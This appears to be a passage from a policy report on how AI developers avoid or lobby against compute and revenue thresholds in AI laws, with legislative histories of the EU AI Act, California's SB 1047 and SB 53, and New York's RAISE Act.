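A developer just above a compute threshold can get below it with a small cut in training data. The model with 200 billion parameters in the earlier example exceeds the EU threshold if it trains on 9 trillion tokens, but stays just under it with 8.3 trillion. That is 8 percent less data, and the model would probably lose little capability. A developer that planned to use five times the threshold would have to cut its compute by 80 percent. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, argue that compute is hard to game because large reductions make a model less capable.

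That protection weakens when developers can improve models in other ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises four that Pistillo and Villalobos identify: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a finished model more computing power when it answers questions. The last requires no additional training, and none of the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* surveys counts it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

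Developers can also exploit the rules for what counts toward a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that it had used to teach V3. DeepSeek had no threshold to avoid, but the same accounting could put a model below one.

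The European Commission has closed part of this gap. Its guidelines count a larger model's compute toward the total for any smaller model derived from it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But the guidelines also accept estimates within a 30 percent margin of error (WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025)). A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could underestimate its compute by 20 percent and report 0.96 × 10^25.

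If compute used for safety work counted toward the threshold, a developer near the threshold could get below it by doing less of that work. Casper and colleagues would therefore exclude activities that only reduce risks to society, provided the developer can justify each exclusion to an auditor.

The jump in duties is larger at the EU's compute threshold than at California's, which by itself brings only basic duties. The EU's extra duties apply to particular models, so a developer can gain by keeping one model below the threshold even if its others are above it. In California, a large developer that already has a frontier model must keep its safety framework whatever the size of its next model. But the European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, which reduces the gain from stopping just short of it.

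Compute thresholds need updating more than most thresholds. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower them, but developers have been using four to five times more compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models, including some that are no longer at the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Raising it would focus regulators' attention on the largest models, but would also exempt any dangerous model between the old and new thresholds unless the Commission designated it.

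### Revenue

A company near a revenue threshold can delay a sale until the next year or turn down a contract. In California, it cannot easily hide revenue in a subsidiary, because the law counts affiliates. Most companies would gain little from staying below the threshold. If the extra duties for large developers cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, it would benefit only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $550 million. A fast-growing AI company could pass through that range in a few months. A company that loses money on each sale might have more reason to wait, but it would risk losing customers to rivals.

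Obligations jump sharply at $500 million in revenue, where California's framework duty and civil penalties both begin. If legislators leave that threshold fixed, inflation and growth will bring more companies under the law over time. Leaving a compute threshold fixed is riskier because efficient new models can fall below it.

A rule with two thresholds is easier to avoid if it covers only developers that exceed both than if exceeding either is enough. California's strictest duties apply only to developers above both the compute line and the revenue line, so a company can escape them by staying below whichever is easier. Casper and colleagues recommend covering developers that exceed either a compute threshold or a development cost threshold. A developer could switch between machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, and human-written data, which is expensive but takes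 none. This would not help it escape the rule, because reducing one measure would raise the other. The drawback is that such a rule covers more developers, including some that pose little risk.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing coverage on a company's characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research, rather than on compute, partly because developers have an incentive to keep models just below a compute threshold. Spending is harder to reduce without falling behind competitors, though a company near a spending threshold could still reclassify some of it.

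### Whether AI developers bunch

Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching among AI models, and there are too few models for a convincing one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. If a researcher expected five models just below a threshold, chance alone would produce eight or more about 13 percent of the time, assuming models fell on either side independently.

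Measurement error makes the test harder still. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, and Erben and colleagues report that the two standard methods of estimating it can give results that differ by a factor of two. A model that used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold, might therefore appear in the data at 1.8 × 10^25, well above it. Outside estimates of compute are far less precise than French employment records, which can distinguish a firm with 49 workers from one with 50.

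A model may also fall below a threshold for ordinary commercial reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so OpenAI had good reason to build one regardless of any law.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. This could catch a developer that leaves part of its training out of the report, but it would also flag one that had found a more efficient method. Planning documents would be better evidence. If they showed that a developer cut a training run from 9 trillion tokens to 8.3 trillion shortly after its lawyers explained the threshold, a regulator could infer the reason from that case alone.

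## Lobbying records: who seeks relief from AI rules

A developer near a threshold can change its training plans to stay below it or lobby legislators to move it. Lobbying leaves more of a public record, but no single source lists what each company asked for and whether it succeeded, so researchers have to combine several incomplete sources.

### What the records contain

American companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter which bills and issues they lobbied on and how much they spent in total. Lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Companies don't have to divide their spending by issue, so any such total depends on an assumption about how much of it concerned AI. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) count lobbyists instead and find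 that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI, though some may spend little time on it. The filings also omit each company's position, so two companies that list the same bill may want opposite things. They cover only federal lobbying, while all the American frontier laws passed so far are state laws.

The EU's Transparency Register has similar gaps. Organisations declare a single yearly cost, often as a range, for all their EU lobbying, so a carmaker's figure combines AI with emissions and trade. The register also leaves out lobbying of national governments in their own capitals, although those governments negotiate EU laws.

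Consultation responses are better evidence of what companies want, because companies set out their requests in writing and governments usually publish them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 American consultations on AI and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to trade associations.

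This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. It is weaker evidence about the information account of lobbying, because what officials most need from a developer is an estimate of its own compliance costs, and a count of citations would miss that estimate if the developer cited no source.

Campaign-finance filings list donors and payments, but payments can pass through intermediaries. Birnbaum (2026) reported on a complaint alleging that two AI-funded committees had sent more than 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. Some political spending never appears in the filings. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the industry, highlights a WIRED investigation into undisclosed advertising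 that a non-profit tied to the same committees bought from social media influencers.

A leaked draft bill can reveal the exact wording a company wants, but leaks are rare and expose only companies that failed to keep their drafts private. Interviews can uncover tactics that don't appear in filings. In 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, who described companies setting the agenda, managing the information officials receive, and gaining influence through academia, the media and their own high status. The interviews predate the AI industry's large election campaigns and all three state frontier laws, so they are mainly useful as history.

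### Who wants what

The closed frontier labs, which keep their models' weights private, disagree with one another. An indicator from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, compares seven developers' lobbying positions. It lists Google and OpenAI as opponents of strict duties for general-purpose models in the EU Act and of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Both also supported a federal override, a law that would cancel state laws on the same subject. Anthropic sought a softer version of SB 1047, then cautiously supported the bill, and opposed the federal override in 2025.

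The indicator should be read with some care. The institute itself lobbied against the override, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Most entries come from press reports, and several links contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to URLs it supplies. The institute found no public information for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, but they may still have lobbied.

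Open-weight developers such as Meta and Mistral want exemptions for open models, and Meta also supports an override. Venture capital firms want lighter rules, including revenue thresholds, for the start-ups they invest in. Machinery makers want their sector's existing safety laws to apply instead of the EU AI Act.

Banks and hospitals mostly buy AI systems, so rules on high-risk uses affect them more than rules on training. They have reason to want regulators to accept the financial or medical rules they already follow, but they could also lobby for stricter rules on AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of established groups in health care, finance, law and education, and that these groups could try to use a central AI regulator to protect themselves.

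Safety, labour and consumer groups mostly oppose relief. Their largest financial ally is Anthropic, which pledged $20 million to the group Public First in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The table's spending figures for OpenAI come from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of the company. The table's entries for banks and hospitals are inferences from the duties those institutions face.

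| Group | Relief sought | Spending on record | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier labs | OpenAI and Google: federal override. Anthropic: override only with a strong federal law | OpenAI's federal lobbying: just under $1.8m in 2024, nearly $3m in 2025, $1.02m in the first quarter of 2026 | Safety groups; Anthropic on some bills |
| Open-weight developers | Exemption for open models; override (Meta) | At least $1m on advertising for the override in 2025 by American Edge, a group that Meta funds | Safety groups; state officials |
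| Venture capital and start-ups | Override; revenue thresholds | Leading the Future network: over $140m raised by April 2026 | Public First; safety groups |
| Industrial manufacturers | Exclusion for products with their own safety laws | No separate figure for AI | Consumer groups |
| Banks and hospitals | Acceptance of existing sector rules; later start dates | No separate figure for AI | Consumer and patient groups |
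| Safety, labour and consumer groups | None; they oppose override and most exemptions | Public First: $20m pledged by Anthropic in February 2026 and $1m from its chief executive | Leading the Future; OpenAI and Meta on some bills |

Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its main aim is a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First formed a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it. The fundraising total in the table is Leading the Future's own figure, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

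In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, though it had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

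Sledge's sources think the groups pulled back because the public had turned against AI. The groups may also give money in safe seats to gain the goodwill of people who will be in Congress anyway, which would fit the exchange account. They seem willing to support either party. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

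Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts AI companies' and investors' gifts to political groups before the midterms at more than $180 million. The Center, which campaigns for tighter election-finance rules and filed the complaint about Delaware companies, includes Anthropic's money in that total, so the figure is not a measure of spending in favour of lighter rules. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's money could influence elections. Bloomberg Government describes Public First as a group that backs candidates, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred an associated non-profit from using the company's gifts for elections.

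### Counting capture in the news

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is most likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI, but they show only that capture is likely, not that it has occurred.

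In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles sampled from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

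Birhane and colleagues recorded 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. But the results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection and only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Labeling also required a lot of judgement. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what a better study should look for, especially private meetings and officials who move to jobs in industry.

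### An exemption for one company or relief for all

A company can lobby for its own exemption or for a weaker rule for everyone. An exemption saves the company money and gives it an advantage over competitors that must still follow the rule. A weaker rule for everyone gives it no such advantage, and some companies will let others pay for the lobbying. But a large frontier lab has trouble getting an exemption that excludes its rivals, because any threshold high enough to exempt Google would also exempt nearly everyone else.

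The number of state laws also affects whether a company is better off seeking exemptions or a federal override. Suppose an exemption from each state law costs a company $3 million in lobbying, while a campaign for a federal override costs $40 million, split equally among four companies. With three state laws, exemptions cost the company $9 million, slightly less than its $10 million share of the override campaign. With 20 state laws, exemptions cost $60 million, while its share of the campaign is still $10 million. The override can also cover laws that states have not yet written.

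Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold draw on the history of privacy, competition and intellectual property law to argue that companies and governments must trade off the risks of fragmented rules against those of arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between jurisdictions. A company that can easily move may benefit from 50 different state laws, because it can threaten to leave the strictest state. An AI developer that sells nationwide gains less from that threat, because a state's laws can still apply to it if it has customers there.

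Congress came close to overriding state AI rules in 2025. The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, with no federal rules to take its place. In earlier submissions to the government, OpenAI had asked for a federal override with a "purely voluntary" national framework, and Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had also asked for federal law to displace state rules. The trade association TechNet suggested a moratorium. A lobbyist told Obsolete that most large companies wanted the ban but thought asking for it directly would look greedy, and so worked through associations.

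TechNet's members included Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the ban "far too blunt an instrument". A researcher who attributed TechNet's requests to all its members would have wrongly counted Anthropic as a supporter of the ban.

Unlike most exemptions, the ban had powerful opponents, including Republican governors, a bipartisan coalition of 40 state attorneys general and more than 140 civil society groups. Public Citizen estimated that the ban would cancel over 200 state laws, so it threatened people who cared about deepfakes, rents or automated phone scams as well as those worried about frontier AI. Its supporters tried to save it by cutting the period to five years and excluding laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In the Grossman–Helpman account of trade agreements, exclusions help an agreement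 pass by removing the strongest opposition. The exclusions here may not have satisfied even the groups they were meant for, because other wording in the amendment seemed to leave the excluded laws at risk.

Since then, supporters of an override have offered federal duties in return. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act combined safety duties for large developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a maximum. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering an override in September, along with a duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic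 risks. Such a bill would make the rules uniform, but it would give developers relief only to the extent that the federal duties it creates are lighter than the state duties it cancels.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The company also published a policy framework under which governments could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and its terms were less demanding than many safety advocates had expected.

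Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

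*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluation, but evaluators need a federal licence under the FRONTIER Act and could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft tells the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Hashim considers the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's on security, loss of control and AI systems that do AI research.

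Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language and left out some measures the company wants. He also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied with this reply, because a company's opening proposal influences what legislators later regard as a reasonable compromise.

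Critics disagree about the motive. Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety, but also describes Anthropic as protecting itself after the executive branch targeted it. Requiring a court order could serve either purpose. The draft reduces what the government can do to developers the law covers, so a record of exemptions alone would not include it. The other labs' private drafts have not leaked, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic asks for more relief than they do.

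### Strict rules that burden rivals

Some companies may want more duties, though the discussion so far has assumed they want fewer. George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them. A large AI company might likewise support strict rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Such a company would probably oppose exemptions for small developers.

Anthropic's record does not fit this simple version. When it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. Its June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta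 as the companies the framework would cover.

A rule can favour one large company over another. If Anthropic already does most of the safety work that a law requires, the law might cost it $5 million and a less careful competitor $20 million. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that, without the bill, labs could face growing incentives to cut back on safety. A company would say this whether it wanted to prevent a race to the bottom or to raise its competitors' costs. Anthropic's position on a proposed rule that improved safety but cost it more than its rivals would be clearer evidence of its motive.

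OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to explain if strict rules generally protect the largest labs. It objected to AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois.

### A study that could test for cause

When a company asks for an exemption and the next draft of the bill contains it, the company may have persuaded the legislators, but they may also have already planned the change, or many small firms may have asked for it too. Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture. They also cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An official's reply to a company therefore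 does not prove influence either.

A better study would treat each request to change a bill as a separate case, much as the tariff studies did with each application for an exclusion. It could have four steps.

1. Choose the bills before looking at the results. The sample should include every frontier AI bill in Congress and the state legislatures over a fixed period, including those that failed.
2. Collect the requests from letters, testimony and consultation responses, and use public-records laws to obtain emails to officials where possible. Record the date of each request and everyone who made it.
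3. Classify each request by whether it would reduce coverage, reduce duties or delay them. Estimate what it would save the company, and record who opposed it. The people doing this should not know whether the request succeeded.
4. Compare successive drafts to see whether legislators granted the request fully, partly or not at all.

The researcher could then compare requests on the same bill, which would remove differences between legislatures and between popular and unpopular bills. If two requests offered similar savings and faced similar opposition, but only the heavily lobbied one succeeded, that would be weak evidence that lobbying worked, because companies may spend most on requests they expect to win.

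An unexpected event, such as the sudden departure of a committee chair who used to employ a company's lobbyist, would give better evidence. If connections matter, that company's requests to the committee should then succeed less often, while other companies' requests should not. Letters that arrived after legislators had settled the text would provide a check. If the requests in those letters appeared to succeed as often as earlier ones, the study would be counting requests for what legislators already intended to do as successful lobbying.

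Political scientists often use close elections to estimate causal effects, because chance largely decides who wins. Researchers could compare districts where a candidate backed by Leading the Future barely won with districts where one barely lost. But the AI groups put so little money into contested general-election races in 2026 that there may be too few cases to compare.

The study needs a large but perhaps feasible sample. If legislators granted 20 percent of ordinary requests and 35 percent of heavily lobbied ones, a researcher would need about 140 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The required number would be higher in practice because requests on the same bill are not independent. Detecting a smaller difference would require many more requests.

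The study would still miss some influence, because a sponsor who consults companies before writing a bill may include an exemption in the first draft, leaving no later change to explain. Researchers would have to compare first drafts with earlier bills in other states and ask the sponsors' staff where the wording came from. Emails and leaked drafts would be the most useful evidence, since a sentence that matches a company's text is much less likely to be a coincidence than a shared preference for lighter rules.

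## Legislative histories of compute and revenue thresholds

Legislatures publish most drafts of a bill, so a researcher can trace a clause through them, date each change, and check who had asked for it beforehand. A specific request, such as an investor's request for a revenue test, is better evidence of influence than a company's request for "flexibility", which almost any weaker draft would match. A threshold copied from a neighbouring state can mislead the researcher, because the state that adopted it may never have bargained over it.

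### Europe's 10^25

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on every "foundation model", whatever its size. That autumn Spain, which was negotiating for the member states, suggested applying the strict duties only to the most capable models.

In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU AI Act, a joint paper by France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models. It called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, both young companies, stood to gain. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigned publicly against strict rules for such models. In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties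 for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission said at the time that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both American. One would expect this result if governments were protecting national companies, but France and Germany had asked for no binding rules on models at all, so the threshold gave them at best part of what they wanted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used 10^26, which no known model had reached. A government that wanted to shelter its developers for several years would have preferred that figure.

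The threshold spared Mistral only briefly. Outside estimates put its largest 2024 models above 10^25 FLOP, so sparing it now required a higher threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold fairly easily, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Erben and colleagues also made a technical case for a change, but in December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25. France and Germany had more success in delaying the rules on high-risk uses. They jointly called for a one-year delay in November 2025, and the Digital Omnibus delayed those rules by more than a year.

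The Commission has done more to settle the lower threshold, at which a model counts as general-purpose. The Act defines such a model by its generality and range of tasks, and gives no number. In April 2025 the Commission held a public consultation on using 10^22 FLOP of training compute as the indicator. Its final guidelines, in July 2025, raised the figure to 10^23 and added that the model must be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 170 billion tokens of text and 10^23 after 1.7 trillion. The change therefore freed many small developers from the basic duties. Many organisations took part in the consultation, so it would be hard to credit the change to any one of them.

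Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. A firm that cannot find out the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The rule protects the many companies that adapt models for law firms or hospitals. Read literally, it also has a gap. If two firms in succession each added 30 percent to the model's training compute, neither would become a provider, even though the total would be 69 percent more than the original developer used.

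### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform about as well. The second clause would have covered efficient models that used less compute. It would also have left developers unsure whether the law applied to them, because they would have had to predict a model's performance and compare it with the state of the art.

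Later amendments removed the performance clause and added a second condition, that the training run's computing cost more than $100 million. Wiener presented this as a guarantee to start-ups. At the chip prices in the earlier example, 10^26 operations cost about $110 million, so at first the condition would have exempted almost nobody. But once computing became 10 percent cheaper, a developer could have used more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and been exempt. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute threshold, but the cost condition would have remained.

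The treatment of fine-tuning also changed. By August 2024, a company that fine-tuned a covered model took on duties for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, responsibility stayed with the original developer. This responded directly to start-ups that built on open models, and it shifted the burden towards developers such as Meta that released them.

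SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties above its threshold than any now in force in California. According to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a state Assembly committee, the bill would have required safeguards and outside audits before release and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board for frontier models.

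Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 to the end, despite the concessions on scope. Unlike the exclusions in Grossman and Helpman's trade agreements, the bill's exemptions didn't cover the strongest opponents, the large companies that had most of the lobbyists. They went instead to start-ups, which had sympathetic stories. Investors kept objecting on behalf of the start-ups, partly because they expected some of them to grow large enough for the bill to apply.

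Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a stated reason that was nearly the reverse of the industry's. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument for the performance clause that Wiener had removed. Newsom may have meant it, but he was also under pressure from the state's largest industry and had reason to choose an objection that sounded tough. His later actions are weak evidence of his motive. He asked for expert advice on thresholds, and a year later he signed a bill whose main duties reached fewer developers.

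### The revenue test arrives

In the July 2025 version of SB 53, the duty to publish a safety framework applied to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The version Governor Newsom signed in September kept that threshold for the basic duties but required a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Andreessen Horowitz had asked for a test of this kind on May 28. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) describe legislators asking the firm how to "carve out Little Tech", its name for start-ups. The weakest part of their three-part answer concerns compute. They argue that chips improve so fast that any compute threshold soon covers everyone, citing a 2023 proposal by the campaign group PauseAI to require approval for models above 1 billion parameters. In *What Counts as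 an AI Startup?*, an interview published by the firm, Appenzeller calls any fixed figure "just a time bomb" and says chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. At his figure of four quadrillion operations a second, one of today's chips would need about 790 years to perform 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold gain, it would still need more than nine months. Such gains are a good reason to review the threshold every few years, but they will not soon let hobbyists exceed it on laptops.

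Appenzeller and Perault's objection to cost tests is much stronger. Several companies can now contribute to one model. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million, legislators have to decide whether the new model cost $10 million or $50 million, and the second company may not know what the first one spent. They also estimate that up to 90 percent of the real cost comes before the final training run, in experiments and failed attempts. A test that counts only the final run can miss most of the spending, while one that counts everything may cover a small company trying to catch up.

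The last part of the argument is that revenue shows who can afford to comply. A company with large sales can hire lawyers and auditors, but Appenzeller describes start-ups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science, for whom an impact report would be a serious interruption. Revenue also comes from selling a product, so a revenue threshold fits his firm's preference for regulating how people use AI rather than how developers build it.

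*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, gives Safe Superintelligence as a counterexample to a revenue-only test. The laboratory, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was worth $32 billion by the post's latest figure. The post calls the gap in such a test the "Ilya loophole". A laboratory like this can pay for a safety framework more easily than a company with $600 million in sales and heavy losses. It lacks customers, but a model can be dangerous without them. Thieves can steal a model's weights before its developer has sold anything, and the model can cause harm while the developer is using it internally.

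A compute threshold can also be applied earlier than a revenue threshold, because a developer can calculate compute before training, whereas revenue comes after release, sometimes long after. California's threshold uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in February would not become a "large" developer until the following January.

Appenzeller and Perault did not disclose in the post that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had a stake in this kind of laboratory. It invested in Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Both were young developers with little revenue when they raised the money. The firm's stake does not make the arguments wrong. It is unclear whether either company had passed 10^26 operations, but if they did, they would save the most from a revenue test.

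California adopted the form of threshold the firm wanted but set it much lower, at $500 million in revenue. Appenzeller and Perault suggest borrowing a $550 billion cutoff from a congressional antitrust bill, and speak well of a Texas proposal to set the threshold at $100 billion in revenue. In 2025, either figure would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of two of the most capable model families in the world. In the later interview, the firm complains that one start-up reached $500 million in annualised revenue in about 15 months with few staff, and would now be in the same class as Google. The start-up would be in that class only if it had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, which companies that sell software built on other developers' models generally have not done.

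This lobbying may have produced the revenue test, but the only evidence is that the timing and wording match. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Newsom had already vetoed an earlier bill of his, so he had a motive to narrow this one without any new request. Expert advice is a less likely source. In the report Newsom had commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic measures of company size, such as number of employees, because small AI companies can build very capable models.

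The July text also required developers to hire outside auditors from 2030, but the final text dropped this duty, so large developers got relief at the same time as small ones. Under the tariff models, exemptions might lead legislators to impose tougher duties on those still covered. If that had happened here, the audit duty should have remained once smaller developers were exempt.

SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run together with any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model, and sets no minimum for the fine-tuning. This brings back a problem that SB 1047 had solved. On one reading, a start-up that spends $50,000 adapting an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has "trained" a frontier model. California's revenue test would exempt the start-up from the framework requirement but not from the basic duties. The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER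 Act has almost the same wording and would benefit from something like the EU's one-third rule.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used cost tests to define the models and developers it covered. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This clause addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, because distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. A large developer was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one of them.

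In the Andreessen Horowitz interview, Perault criticizes spending thresholds. Besides the problem of dividing costs between companies, he points out that some bills set a spending total without saying how many years of spending count toward it. A company that spent $20 million a year could then cross a $100 million threshold in its sixth year without ever becoming large.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to amend it. According to press reports at the time, she had first proposed replacing the entire text with California's statute. The amended law adopts California's compute and revenue thresholds. It drops the distillation clause and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers had asked for uniform state rules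 and lighter duties, while investors had asked for a threshold based on revenue instead of cost. Copying California's statute could satisfy both groups.

The new test is broader for some developers and narrower for others. A company with $600 million in revenue that spent $80 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have been exempt under the June version, but is now a large developer. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training and had no revenue now owes only the basic duties, rather than the full set it would have owed under the June version.

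| Bill | Earlier test for the main duties | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and over $100m in computing cost |
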